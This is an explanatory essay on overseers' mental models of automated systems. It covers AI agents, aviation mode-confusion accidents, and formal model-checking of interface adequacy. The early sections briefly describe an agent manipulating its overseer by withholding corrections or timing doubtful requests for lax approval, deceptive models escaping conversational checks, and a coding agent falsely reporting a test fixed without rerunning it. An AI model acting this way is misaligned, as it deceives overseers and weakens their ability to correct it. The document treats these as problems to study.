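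The study used pairs of people, so it doesn't show how well a model understands its own human partner. The labels are also participants' own reports, mostly from after the session, and people may misremember or rationalise. Participants' sense of being aligned did not reliably predict success. They reported more alignment when the Guide could see the drawing, but their routes were no more accurate (65 per cent correct, against 67 when the Guide could not see it).

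### A system that teaches its overseer

Kim and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which a language model uses what it knows about its user to teach her about itself. Over a long conversation, the model would work out what she understands and where she is mistaken, and offer explanations without being asked. An agent might notice from the manager's instructions that she thinks it remembers last week's rules, and tell her that it doesn't.

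The proposal compares the model to a good teacher, who sets problems slightly beyond what a pupil can manage alone. In one hypothetical example, a chess program finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It then designs puzzles to teach her an idea that no human player has had. Unlike most work on explanation, the proposal treats better human understanding as a goal in itself, whether or not it improves a particular decision. It remains a proposal, and testing it would be difficult because each person's replies change the model's next response.

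A model could also use its knowledge of a user to manipulate her. It could leave a misunderstanding uncorrected, or choose the explanation that will stop her asking questions. Kim and colleagues accept that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways. They also say their approach may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work if a model might be deceptive, because conversation can miss important behaviour. In such cases they recommend examining the model's internal workings. They also suggest combining the two methods: researchers would alter parts of a model while questioning it, and check whether its explanations fit the changes.

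Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, an agent may be manipulating someone when it steers her into situations where she acts against her own preferences. For example, an agent would meet this definition if it learned that a manager approves everything late on a Friday and saved its doubtful requests for then. But applying the definition requires knowing which of the manager's choices are mistakes, and her behaviour can't establish that. A more practical check is to test whether she becomes better at predicting what the agent will do. Her satisfaction with its explanations is poor evidence, since in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgment.

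Privacy is a separate problem, because even an honest system has to collect information about its overseer. To know whether she is paying attention, it might track her eyes or her typing, and her employer could use the same data to judge her work. The system can get much of the benefit with less intrusion. For example, it needs to know that a manager can't answer until three o'clock, but not that she is at a medical appointment. The overseer should also be able to see and correct what the system has recorded about her. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model write a summary after a teaching conversation so that people can check their understanding, and the summary could also include the model's assumptions about the user.

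### Limits and surroundings

A system may have information about its own limits and still not act on it. Upreti and colleagues describe a benchmark called MIRROR, which tested sixteen language models' knowledge of their own abilities. This knowledge often failed to carry over to new tasks or to change after feedback. Some models also had signals about how reliable they were but didn't use them when choosing what to do. If an agent reports low confidence and then carries on, the warning makes the work safer only if its overseer has time to respond.

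Agents can also lose track of what they have done. In an example by Upreti and colleagues, a coding agent has to fix a failing test. It corrects one line, and a different test failure appears. It then edits the file again, accidentally restores the original mistake and, without rerunning it, reports that the test is fixed. Each step might look reasonable on its own, but the agent is wrong about what the file contains, and its confident report misleads the overseer too.

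An agent has a harder time detecting mistakes about its surroundings, because it knows them mostly through what its tools return. If the clinic's test calendar is a good copy, it returns the same names and times as the live one, so everything the agent has seen fits both possibilities. An observer trying to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes faces the same kind of ambiguity. Telling the agent that it is in a test doesn't solve the problem if the person who set up the test accidentally connected it to the live system, because the person and the agent would then share the same false belief.

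Mistaking the live calendar for a test copy is more harmful than the reverse, because the agent may send false messages to patients, whereas the opposite mistake may waste time on requests for permission. The agent should therefore treat a system as live unless it has good evidence otherwise, and stop when what it finds doesn't fit what it was told. The clinic can also block outgoing messages from the test calendar, which protects patients even if the agent and the manager are both wrong about where the agent is working.

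## Automation surprises in aviation

Like the clinic manager, a pilot flying on autopilot needs to know what a machine will do with his instructions. Airliners also record what the crew says and what the computers do, so investigators can compare the two after an accident.

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input. On some autopilots, one knob sets either the rate or the angle of descent, depending on the mode. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the machine is in or what that mode does. It can lead an operator to make a mode error, or to do nothing when they need to intervene.

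In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its crew did not expect or fails to do what they expected. Crews often discover a mode confusion through such a surprise. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that crews usually notice the aircraft behaving oddly before they notice anything on the displays. They may see, for instance, that it has flown past the point where it should have started its descent, and by then there may be little time to recover. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

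Early automated devices changed mode only when someone commanded it, so an operator who remembered his last command knew the mode. Modern autopilots also change mode when they reach a target or when the aircraft nears a safety limit. In 1990, an A320 crashed at Bangalore after entering "open descent" mode, in which the engines idle and the autopilot keeps up speed by lowering the nose. The crew noticed the mode ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that a pilot could enter this mode in three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was already levelling off at the previous one. They infer that the pilot did this without realising how close he was to his old target, so he did not expect the mode to change.

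### What pilots knew about their flight computers

Sarter and Woods had already been studying the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Forty-five per cent of respondents agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with problems to report may have been more likely to reply, so the descriptions of incidents are more informative than the percentage.

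Many of these concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer works out its own descent path. In one case, air traffic control had told the crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not updated the computer. The aircraft flew past the displayed start of its descent without descending, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer tried to regain its path by descending at 6,000 feet a minute. Another 28 reports described mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Data entry accounted for 54 more, mainly because the airline was using three versions of the software and an entry that one version accepted might fail in another.

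The researchers then watched ten crews in 15 training sessions for the same aircraft. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly, but some of what they learned was what psychologists call inert knowledge. A pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle did in a normal takeoff might be unable to use that knowledge when asked about an abandoned takeoff.

To test this more systematically, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly a simulated hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft before and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Most handled routine tasks well. The researchers also asked the pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the levers towards takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it. Sixteen pilots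 left out that step. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Because they were only answering a question, we can't know what they would have done in a simulated emergency.

Other gaps in the pilots' knowledge were just as basic. Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beam, and seven more combined a method that works with one that doesn't. When the researchers switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down, the signal's indications disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice they were missing, although they were looking straight at the display.

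The pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this." They could usually avoid the parts of the system they understood least, so ordinary flights seldom exposed these gaps. This may be why the simulator revealed more problems than the researchers expected from the survey. The sample was small and came from one airline, but the same weaknesses appeared in the survey, the training sessions and the simulator.

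### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 of them on the A320.

The crew probably believed that the autopilot would follow a gentle slope. The cockpit recorder captured the captain mentioning an angle of 3.3 degrees while preparing for the approach. The autopilot instead flew a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. One knob set both the angle and the descent rate, and both appeared in the same window. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-111*, the window would have read "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate, with the active mode marked nearby. The normal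 rate on this approach was about 800 feet a minute, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. Its figures for distance and height imply that the aircraft descended at an angle of roughly 11 degrees.

The crew could have noticed the difference from the primary flight display, which showed the rate of descent, or by checking height against distance, which would have shown that the aircraft was far too low. It hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300 feet. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, and the aircraft crashed about 15 seconds later. It had no ground proximity warning system, because France did not require one and Air Inter had found that early versions gave too many false alarms.

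The investigators never established exactly what went wrong. The pilots may have forgotten to change the mode, tried and failed to change it, or misread the number. The commission thought a fault in the control unit very improbable, although another A320's unit corrupted a selected value later that year. It also criticised the two pilots, who had never flown together, for saying little to each other, leaving out required callouts, and both concentrating on lining up with the runway.

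But the commission also concluded, in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, a chapter of the same report, that lapses in cross-checking could recur "whatever the level of training may be". It objected to small letters and numbers that a pilot has to look at directly and decode. It asked for the selected rate or angle to appear on the primary flight display too, and for the window on the control unit to show it in unambiguous units. Airbus later changed the window so that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300".

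### Nagoya, 1994

The crew of the China Airlines Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994 knew which mode the aircraft was in. The co-pilot was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally pressed the go-around lever, which puts the aircraft into the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing. Engine power increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. According to the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, the captain noticed the mistake.

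The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese account, describes how accidentally pressing the lever set off the sequence. The crew then switched on the autopilots with go-around mode still active. The co-pilot pushed the control column forward to try to get back to the approach path. The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot could move the whole tailplane, which has more effect, and the harder he pushed, the more it compensated by tilting the tailplane towards a climb. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes the tailplane moving towards its nose-up limit.

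The co-pilot apparently expected that pushing the control column would bring the nose down and override the autopilot. But in go-around mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. The cockpit displayed the mode, but no alarm warned the pilots directly that the tailplane was moving against the elevators. The pilots kept the autopilot on for about 40 seconds after the captain noticed the mode. When the co-pilot stopped pushing, the tailplane was still set for a steep climb. The nose rose sharply, and the aircraft stalled and fell. Seven of the 271 people on board survived (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 1994).

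The co-pilot and the autopilot were both controlling the aircraft, which is dangerous in the same way as a driver and a car both steering. The co-pilot's push was strong evidence that he wanted to descend, but in that mode the autopilot treated it as a disturbance to correct. The manual told pilots to disconnect the autopilot in this situation, so the design was safe only if a surprised pilot remembered the instruction and resisted the natural reaction to push.

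Airbus had reason to doubt that assumption, because by 1991 it had reports of three similar incidents. In 1993 it recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough, but China Airlines had not yet made the change to this aircraft. The Japanese investigation therefore cited deficiencies in the flight-control computer's design as well as pilot error and poor training, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport*.

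### San Francisco, 2013

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the pilot flying believed that the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots, but it was no longer controlling speed by the time he needed it to.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode for changing altitude. But the autopilot was set to the altitude for an abandoned landing, which was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. He was now responsible for the speed but did not know it, so, as in the steering example, neither he nor the automatic throttle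 was controlling it.

The word HOLD appeared at the top of the primary flight display. Neither of the other two pilots in the cockpit at San Francisco noticed the change. The label is unfortunate because a pilot might take it to mean that the system is holding his speed. In Sarter and Woods's earlier experiment, 12 of the 20 pilots did not mention a similar mode on the 737-300 when asked what the display would show during takeoff.

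Besides the mode display, the crew could have noticed the airspeed indicator, which showed the speed falling to about 103 knots, and the thrust levers, which were at idle. A low-speed alert sounded only seconds before impact, too late for the engines to produce enough power. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach and their inadequate monitoring of airspeed. It also listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors. It recommended alerts that warn of low speed early enough for the aircraft's situation.

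### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor gave a reading that was much too high for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS, a program that relied on that one sensor, responded by tilting the tailplane to lower the nose. It did this again each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up and then stopped trimming.

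The Lion Air crew could not have had an accurate mental model of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. They faced a stall warning, instruments that disagreed and a nose that kept dropping. No display identified MCAS or showed that it was active. The aircraft had software to alert the pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. The large trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turned whenever the tailplane moved, but they also turn in normal flight, so the pilots could not have told from the movement alone that a program was acting on false data.

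The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot helping in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tailplane and landed safely. They did not mention switching off the motor in their entry in the aircraft's log, and the next crew did not know to try it.

Boeing had mistaken expectations too. When it assessed the hazard, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tailplane, correct it and, if it continued, switch off the motor. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement without the sensor failure that caused it. The test pilots therefore had none of the warnings that the real crews faced. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and had judged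 the result catastrophic. The Indonesian investigators listed these mistaken assumptions about crew response first among the contributing factors.

Certification therefore depended on a model of the pilot. The safety case relied on pilots to complete the control system, much as an agent might assume its overseer is free to answer, but nobody had tested whether pilots could do this under realistic conditions. The Strasbourg commission had raised this concern about autopilots a quarter of a century earlier, asking authorities to re-examine how likely crews were to notice a previously undetected autopilot failure and how long they would take to correct it.

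The Ethiopian crew knew more about what the machine was doing, but this did not give them enough control over it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had issued a bulletin on how to respond, and the Ethiopian pilots switched off the electric motor. But they had left the engines at takeoff power, and at their speed the forces on the tailplane made the manual wheel very hard to turn. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could still have recovered by following the existing procedures.

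### Training, error, displays or complexity

Poor training plausibly explains much of what happened. The Strasbourg captain was new to the aircraft, and Asiana's pilots had not learned when the automatic throttle stops controlling speed. But Sarter and Woods found similar gaps in pilots with about 1,000 hours in such cockpits. Woods and Sarter quote a training manager's complaint that manufacturers were building "a system that takes more time than we have for training people". No airline could have trained its pilots on MCAS while Boeing kept it out of the manual.

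Crews clearly made errors too. Three pilots at San Francisco failed to watch their airspeed, which is among the first things a student pilot learns to do. But "error" doesn't explain why several qualified people missed the same thing, so the only remedy it suggests is to tell the next crew to be more careful. Accident reports often cite "loss of situation awareness", but this may be no better, and psychologists dispute whether it explains anything.

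Bad displays and excessive complexity are hard to separate as causes of automation surprises. A pilot who understands a mode perfectly can manage with a poor display, and a good display can make up for some ignorance. A pilot who can't see what the automation did also has little chance of correcting his mental model of it. Woods and Sarter describe these accidents as breakdowns in coordination between people and automation, rather than the fault of either alone. They point out that such breakdowns happen occasionally in service and are mostly harmless, because skilled crews compensate. An accident requires other factors as well, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or an unusual approach.

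That makes the account hard to refute. After any crash with the automation switched on, someone can say that the crew expected it to do something else. This explanation is informative only if there is evidence of a particular false belief apart from the crash, and if that belief points to a remedy that "pilot error" would not. The Strasbourg crash comes close to meeting this test. The captain had spoken of 3.3 degrees, and the similarity of "-3.3" and "-33" suggested a specific change to the display. The San Francisco crash meets it, since the pilot told investigators what he had expected the throttle to do, and pilots in a simulator 20 years earlier had failed to anticipate a similar mode.

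The simple version of the account fails at Nagoya, because the captain had recognised the mode but the crew did not understand what it did when a pilot pushed on the column. For Lion Air, describing a "mismatch" between the crew and MCAS only restates that nobody had told the crew about MCAS. The idea of a mismatch is more useful when applied to Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which the company could have tested before the aircraft carried passengers. It explains even less about the Ethiopian accident than about Lion Air, because the remaining problems were speed, physical force and the time left to act.

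The account also explains how an accident begins better than why nobody stopped it. A false belief about the descent mode may have started the dive at Strasbourg, but it doesn't explain why neither pilot checked the altitude for most of a minute. An explanation of that has to include the lack of communication between the pilots and the lack of a ground warning.

### What regulators changed

Within a month of the Strasbourg crash, French authorities warned airlines about confusing the two descent modes, according to the commission's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*. Changing the certification rules took much longer. When Europe certified the A320, a special condition already required the cockpit to show the active mode and did not accept a button's position as sufficient indication. The A320 did show its mode, but requiring information to be displayed does not ensure that a busy pilot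 will take it in.

In 1996 the FAA, working with foreign authorities, manufacturers and airlines, published a broad review of how crews and automated cockpits interact. Soon afterwards, the US airlines' trade association updated its training advice and told carriers to act in the near term (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). In 2006 the FAA revised its autopilot standard, which now requires designs to minimise confusion about the system's behaviour and to show mode changes as well as the current mode. The standard also requires that a pilot who overpowers the autopilot does not create a hazard by doing so, which addresses what happened at Nagoya.

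A broader US rule followed in 2013, some years after a similar European one. It requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously to the crew, and to let them intervene as needed for their task. Designers must also help crews detect and recover from their own mistakes, as far as practicable. These requirements are close to the Delft group's demand for compatible representations, and meeting them is a condition for selling an aircraft. It is difficult to show that a design meets them. Pilots' opinions are one kind of evidence. Computer scientists have also shown, using an MD-88 autopilot that could fly through its selected altitude, that formal analysis can find problems like this.

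The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States after the FAA approved changes in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. The alert for differing sensor readings now works on every aircraft, and pilots practise handling the failure in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess the safety of significant design changes.

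In 2022 the FAA published guidance that treats automation as one part of managing the flight path, alongside manual flying and monitoring by the other pilot. Such guidance can reach crews of any aircraft, while certification rules mostly apply to new designs. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX, for example, as a derivative of an airliner from the 1960s. Pilots will keep flying aircraft with older cockpits for decades, so much of their protection against mode confusion still depends on training and on telling each other what the display shows.

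## Testing formally whether an interface is adequate

Training and conversation can protect a crew from mode confusion only if the display gives them enough information. Before anyone uses the machine, designers can test whether a user who sees the display and understands the machine in a certain way can always tell what it will do next, in as much detail as her task requires. If the machine has a finite number of states, a computer can check every possible sequence of events.

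The human-factors researcher Asaf Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed a method for formally testing whether an interface is adequate in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (2000) and later papers. They describe both the machine and the user's mental model as finite state machines. A finite state machine lists the possible states and, for each state, the events that can happen and the state each event leads to. A desk lamp, for example, has two states, on and off, and pressing its switch changes it from one to the other.

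### The method

The method has five steps:

1. Describe the machine, including any states and changes that its display doesn't show.
2. Describe the user's model, using the manual, the training and the display.
3. Specify the task by sorting the machine's states into groups that the user must be able to tell apart. She can ignore differences within a group.
4. Combine the two descriptions into a composite model. The machine and the user's model start in matching states. An event that the user can perceive moves both of them, and a hidden event moves only the machine. The composite contains every pair of states that they can reach together.
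5. Search those pairs for faults.

The composite can contain three kinds of fault. In an error state, the machine is in one group while the user's model puts it in another. In a blocking state, the user can trigger a mode change that her model leaves out. In an augmenting state, her model includes a change that the machine can't make at that point. Her model is adequate for the task if the composite has none of these faults.

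Adequacy is therefore a precise form of compatibility that doesn't require similarity. The user's model can leave out most of the machine, as long as nothing it leaves out affects what she has to predict.

### Two states called HOLD

Suppose a builder operates a hoist from the ground, where she can't see the platform. She has one button and a display that shows CLIMB, HOLD or OFF. The hoist's software has two states in which the display shows HOLD. In the "waiting" state, the platform has paused on its way up, and pressing the button makes it climb again. In the "finished" state, the platform's run is over, and pressing the button switches the hoist off. The software moves from waiting to finished when the crew upstairs unload the last crate, but the builder gets no signal that this has happened.

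Her task is to know whether a press will make the hoist climb or switch it off. The table shows how four possible beliefs about the button would work out:

| What she believes a press does in HOLD | If the hoist is waiting | If the hoist is finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It makes the hoist climb. | Correct | Error: the hoist switches off. |
| It switches the hoist off. | Error: the hoist climbs. | Correct |
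| It does nothing. | Blocking: the hoist climbs. | Blocking: the hoist switches off. |
| It does one or the other. | True, but she can't tell which. | True, but she can't tell which. |

If the manufacturer disabled the button in the finished state, the belief that a press makes the hoist climb would produce an augmenting state there instead of an error.

No training can give her an adequate model of this hoist. Suppose that on two mornings she sees, hears and does exactly the same things until she presses the button, but the crew have unloaded the last crate on only one of them. Whatever her training, she will make the same prediction both times. The hoist climbs on one morning and switches off on the other, so one of her predictions must be wrong. Explaining the two states would tell her why she can't predict the result, but it wouldn't enable her to predict it. The manufacturer has to change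 the display, for example by showing WAIT and DONE, or make the button do the same thing in both states.

The shared label is not a fault in itself. If a bell rang whenever the crew unloaded the last crate, training would be enough, because the builder could learn a model with two HOLD states and switch from one to the other when she heard the bell. The label would also be harmless to a foreman who only records how long the display shows HOLD. For his task, CLIMB and OFF belong in the same group, and he only needs to know that a press ends the HOLD. Whether an interface is adequate therefore depends on the task, so designers can't judge it without a task specification.

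### The climb that did not stop

Researchers have analysed a real problem with the MD-88 airliner. In 1995 Everett Palmer described five altitude deviations from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. In one deviation, air traffic control had told the crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set that altitude, which also switched on, or "armed", a limit that should have stopped the climb there. At 4,000 feet he changed the way the autopilot was climbing. Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically began levelling off. A tenth of a second later, he turned a wheel to select a faster climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet, and he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

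His diagnosis was wrong, because the limit had been on. The autopilot had switched the limit off on entering its levelling-off mode, since that mode would normally end the climb. When the captain selected a new climb rate, he also cancelled the levelling-off mode, so nothing remained to stop the climb. The only sign was that the word ALT had disappeared from a small window. He couldn't have read that in a tenth of a second, but at 4,000 feet a minute he then had about 15 seconds to notice it.

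*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) tested whether a computer could have found the problem. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, its mode (climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding an altitude) and whether the altitude limit was on. Six events could change them: the pilot could select any of the three modes other than levelling off or press the button for the limit, and the aircraft could come near the selected altitude or reach it.

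The pilot's model had a single variable, whether he thought the limit was on. He expected the button to switch the limit on and off, and the limit to stay on until the aircraft reached the selected altitude. His model did not include the levelling-off mode. The checker tested whether the pilot would think the limit was on exactly when the autopilot was set to stop at the selected altitude, either because the limit was on or because the aircraft was already levelling off.

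The checker found the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds. It then tested a repair proposed by Palmer and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who had found the original problem by studying a formal description by hand. Their repair kept the limit on until the autopilot began to hold an altitude. The checker found another problem in the repaired version, and a third after Rushby adjusted it:

| Version of the autopilot | Sequence that breaks the rule | Mismatch |
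| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The pilot switches on the limit, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb rate. | He expects the climb to stop, but the limit is off. |
| Leveson and Palmer's repair | The pilot switches on the limit and then tells the autopilot to hold the current altitude. | He expects the limit to apply when he resumes the climb, but holding has switched it off. |
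| Repair in which holding leaves the limit on | The pilot switches on the limit, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot presses the limit's button again. | He expects to have cancelled the limit, but the aircraft still levels off. |

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other things the autopilot should do, and the checker quickly found one such conflict. In the last version, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button for the limit while levelling off, and the checker found no errors in the seven states the system could reach.

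That clean result depends partly on how Rushby wrote the last change, which stops the button from affecting either the autopilot or the pilot's belief during levelling off. A pilot who still thought the button always worked could press it then and wrongly believe that he had cancelled the limit. The checker didn't cover this case because the model no longer contained the event. The pilot would need to learn about the levelling-off mode, which the original mental model left out, so a display or a lesson would still be needed. Rushby acknowledges that the best solution isn't obvious, and says he doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot.

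Even so, the exercise shows why formal checking is useful alongside tests with people. A test pilot behaves much more like an airline pilot than a single variable does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The checker represents the pilot crudely, with that one variable, and tries every sequence. It also doesn't require knowing what any pilot actually believes, because a designer can test a plausible belief or the model that the training manual teaches. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (Campos and Harrison, 2001) applied model checking to the same altitude problem but described the interface differently.

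Rushby also analysed an autopilot with a related problem. The aircraft climbs at a set rate and stops only if the selected altitude is still ahead of it, but a capture mode that begins automatically near that altitude complicates this rule. Degani and Heymann had studied an autopilot with the same modes, and Rushby cites their case as an example of a display that can leave a pilot unable to predict the result of an action.

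### Generating the smallest adequate model

A designer may not have a user's model to test, or may want to know the least that a user must learn. In *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) show how a computer can generate such a model from a description of the machine. They divide events into commands, which the user controls; observations, which the machine produces and the user can perceive; and internal events, which the user can't perceive.

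Their standard for an adequate model is called full control. Suppose the machine and the user's model have gone through the same sequence of commands and observations, and are now in states m and u. The model allows full control if, for every pair of states that they can reach in this way:

C(u) = C(m) and O(m) ⊆ O(u)

C stands for the commands available in a state and O for the observations possible in it. The user must know exactly which commands are available and be prepared for every observation the machine can produce. Combéfis and Pecheur also let her expect observations that never come, because she doesn't control observations and an event that never happens is like one that is endlessly delayed. A command missing from her model is much like Degani and Heymann's blocking state, and an extra command is like their augmenting state. To rule out error states as well, Combéfis and Pecheur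 add a "mode-preserving" property, which requires the mode in her model to always match the machine's actual mode.

They illustrate this with a gearbox from one of Heymann and Degani's papers. The driver moves a lever up or down to select the low, medium or high range. The gearbox shifts automatically within each range, and the driver can hear it shift. It has eight states: three gears in low, two in medium and three in high. Pushing the lever up from the low range selects medium if the gearbox is in either of the two lower gears, but high if it is in the third. A driver who knows only which range she is in therefore can't predict which range a push will select.

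The procedure for finding the smallest adequate model starts by grouping states that have the same commands, and then splits a group whenever the same event leads its members to different groups:

1. The driver can only push the lever up in the low range, can only pull it down in the high range, and can do both in medium. This gives three groups.
2. A push leads from the two lower low gears to medium but from the third to high, so the third low gear gets its own group.
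3. When the gearbox shifts up, it goes from the first low gear to the second, but from the second to the third. These destinations are now in different groups, so the first two low gears must be separated as well.
4. No further splits are necessary. The driver needs five states, one for each gear in the low range, one for medium and one for high.

The first and second low gears respond to the lever in the same way, but the driver still has to distinguish them to know when the next shift will take her into third gear. If she couldn't hear the shifts, she would need an indicator, like the builder with the hoist.

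Combéfis and Pecheur also give a condition that guarantees the procedure will produce an adequate model. Any two states that the machine can reach through the same commands and observations must end up in the same group. The hoist fails this condition once the designer lists CLIMB and OFF as modes that the builder must distinguish. The waiting and finished states look the same to her, but a press leads to a different mode from each, so they can't share a group.

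In a larger trial, the two researchers used the user manual of a household air conditioner to build a model with 154 states. The smallest adequate user model had 27. It left out the fan speed, the swinging of the air vents, and whether the machine was currently cooling. It kept the temperature setting because the larger model did not allow the user to press "up" at the highest temperature or "down" at the lowest. When the researchers instead described these presses as allowed but without effect, the temperature was no longer necessary, even though the air conditioner itself would behave the same way. Designers can therefore change what counts as adequate without noticing, so they need to justify such choices by asking what matters to the user.

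Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur extended the approach to a realistic autopilot model, built with a NASA prototyping tool, in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (2014). They propose that a well-designed system is one that users can fully control with a relatively simple model. However, the number of states is a rough measure of simplicity. A person would learn the air conditioner's temperatures as one rule about going up and down a scale, but would have to memorise an exception among the gearbox's five states.

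Generated models can also guide training. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues say in *Learning system abstractions for human operators* that these models should ideally be as small as possible while still allowing full control. Some systems may still be too complex for one operator. For these, *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis* (Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur, 2015) proposes dividing the model into smaller tasks, which an operator can learn one after another or share with colleagues. The chapter *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) examines how people can learn such a model safely.

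### People are not finite state machines

The driver has full control of the gearbox only if she hears and remembers every shift. To test what happens when a pilot's memory fails, Rushby added an event to the model that could reverse the pilot's belief about whether the altitude limit was on at any moment. The checker found many errors. Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that was on whenever the limit was on, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action.

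This is good evidence that a simple display can make up for a bad memory, but only for a pilot who is about to do something. Suppose the limit is off, but the pilot remembers it as on and lets the autopilot climb. He has no reason to check the light, and the aircraft climbs past its intended altitude. Rushby considers it unimportant if the pilot's beliefs and the system's state disagree between the pilot's actions. For an overseer, these disagreements may be the most important kind, because her job is largely to notice when she needs to act. The Asiana crew at San Francisco, for example, lost airspeed because they left the thrust levers alone.

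Users can also know more than the formal description includes. The builder might hear the crew upstairs shouting that they have finished, or notice that the hoist never carries more than ten crates. If the designer left these clues out of the description, the analysis would wrongly show that the builder can't tell the two states apart. A designer shouldn't rely on such clues, since the crew may be quiet one day, but the clues help explain how people manage for years with displays that fail a formal test.

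Large machines are also hard to check because each independent on-off setting doubles the number of possible states, so 20 settings give about a million and 40 give about a trillion. According to Rushby, checkers of the kind he used routinely handled tens of millions of states, and techniques that process many states together could often handle far more. Analysts can also simplify the machine, as Rushby did when he replaced the exact altitude with "near" and "reached", but the result then applies to the simplified machine. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes formal verification as proving things about an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines a checker with a simulation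 of pilots and automation, which can represent the timing and movement that a short list of states leaves out.

Systems built on neural networks are even harder to test formally. The designers of an autopilot, a gearbox or an air conditioner chose its modes and can list them. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and nobody has reduced it to a few modes with consistent behaviour. An analyst could watch the system and label its behaviour "cautious" or "hurried", but it is not guaranteed to do the same thing the next time it looks cautious. If the labels are wrong, a proof based on them does not apply to the system.

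### Checking an agent's permissions

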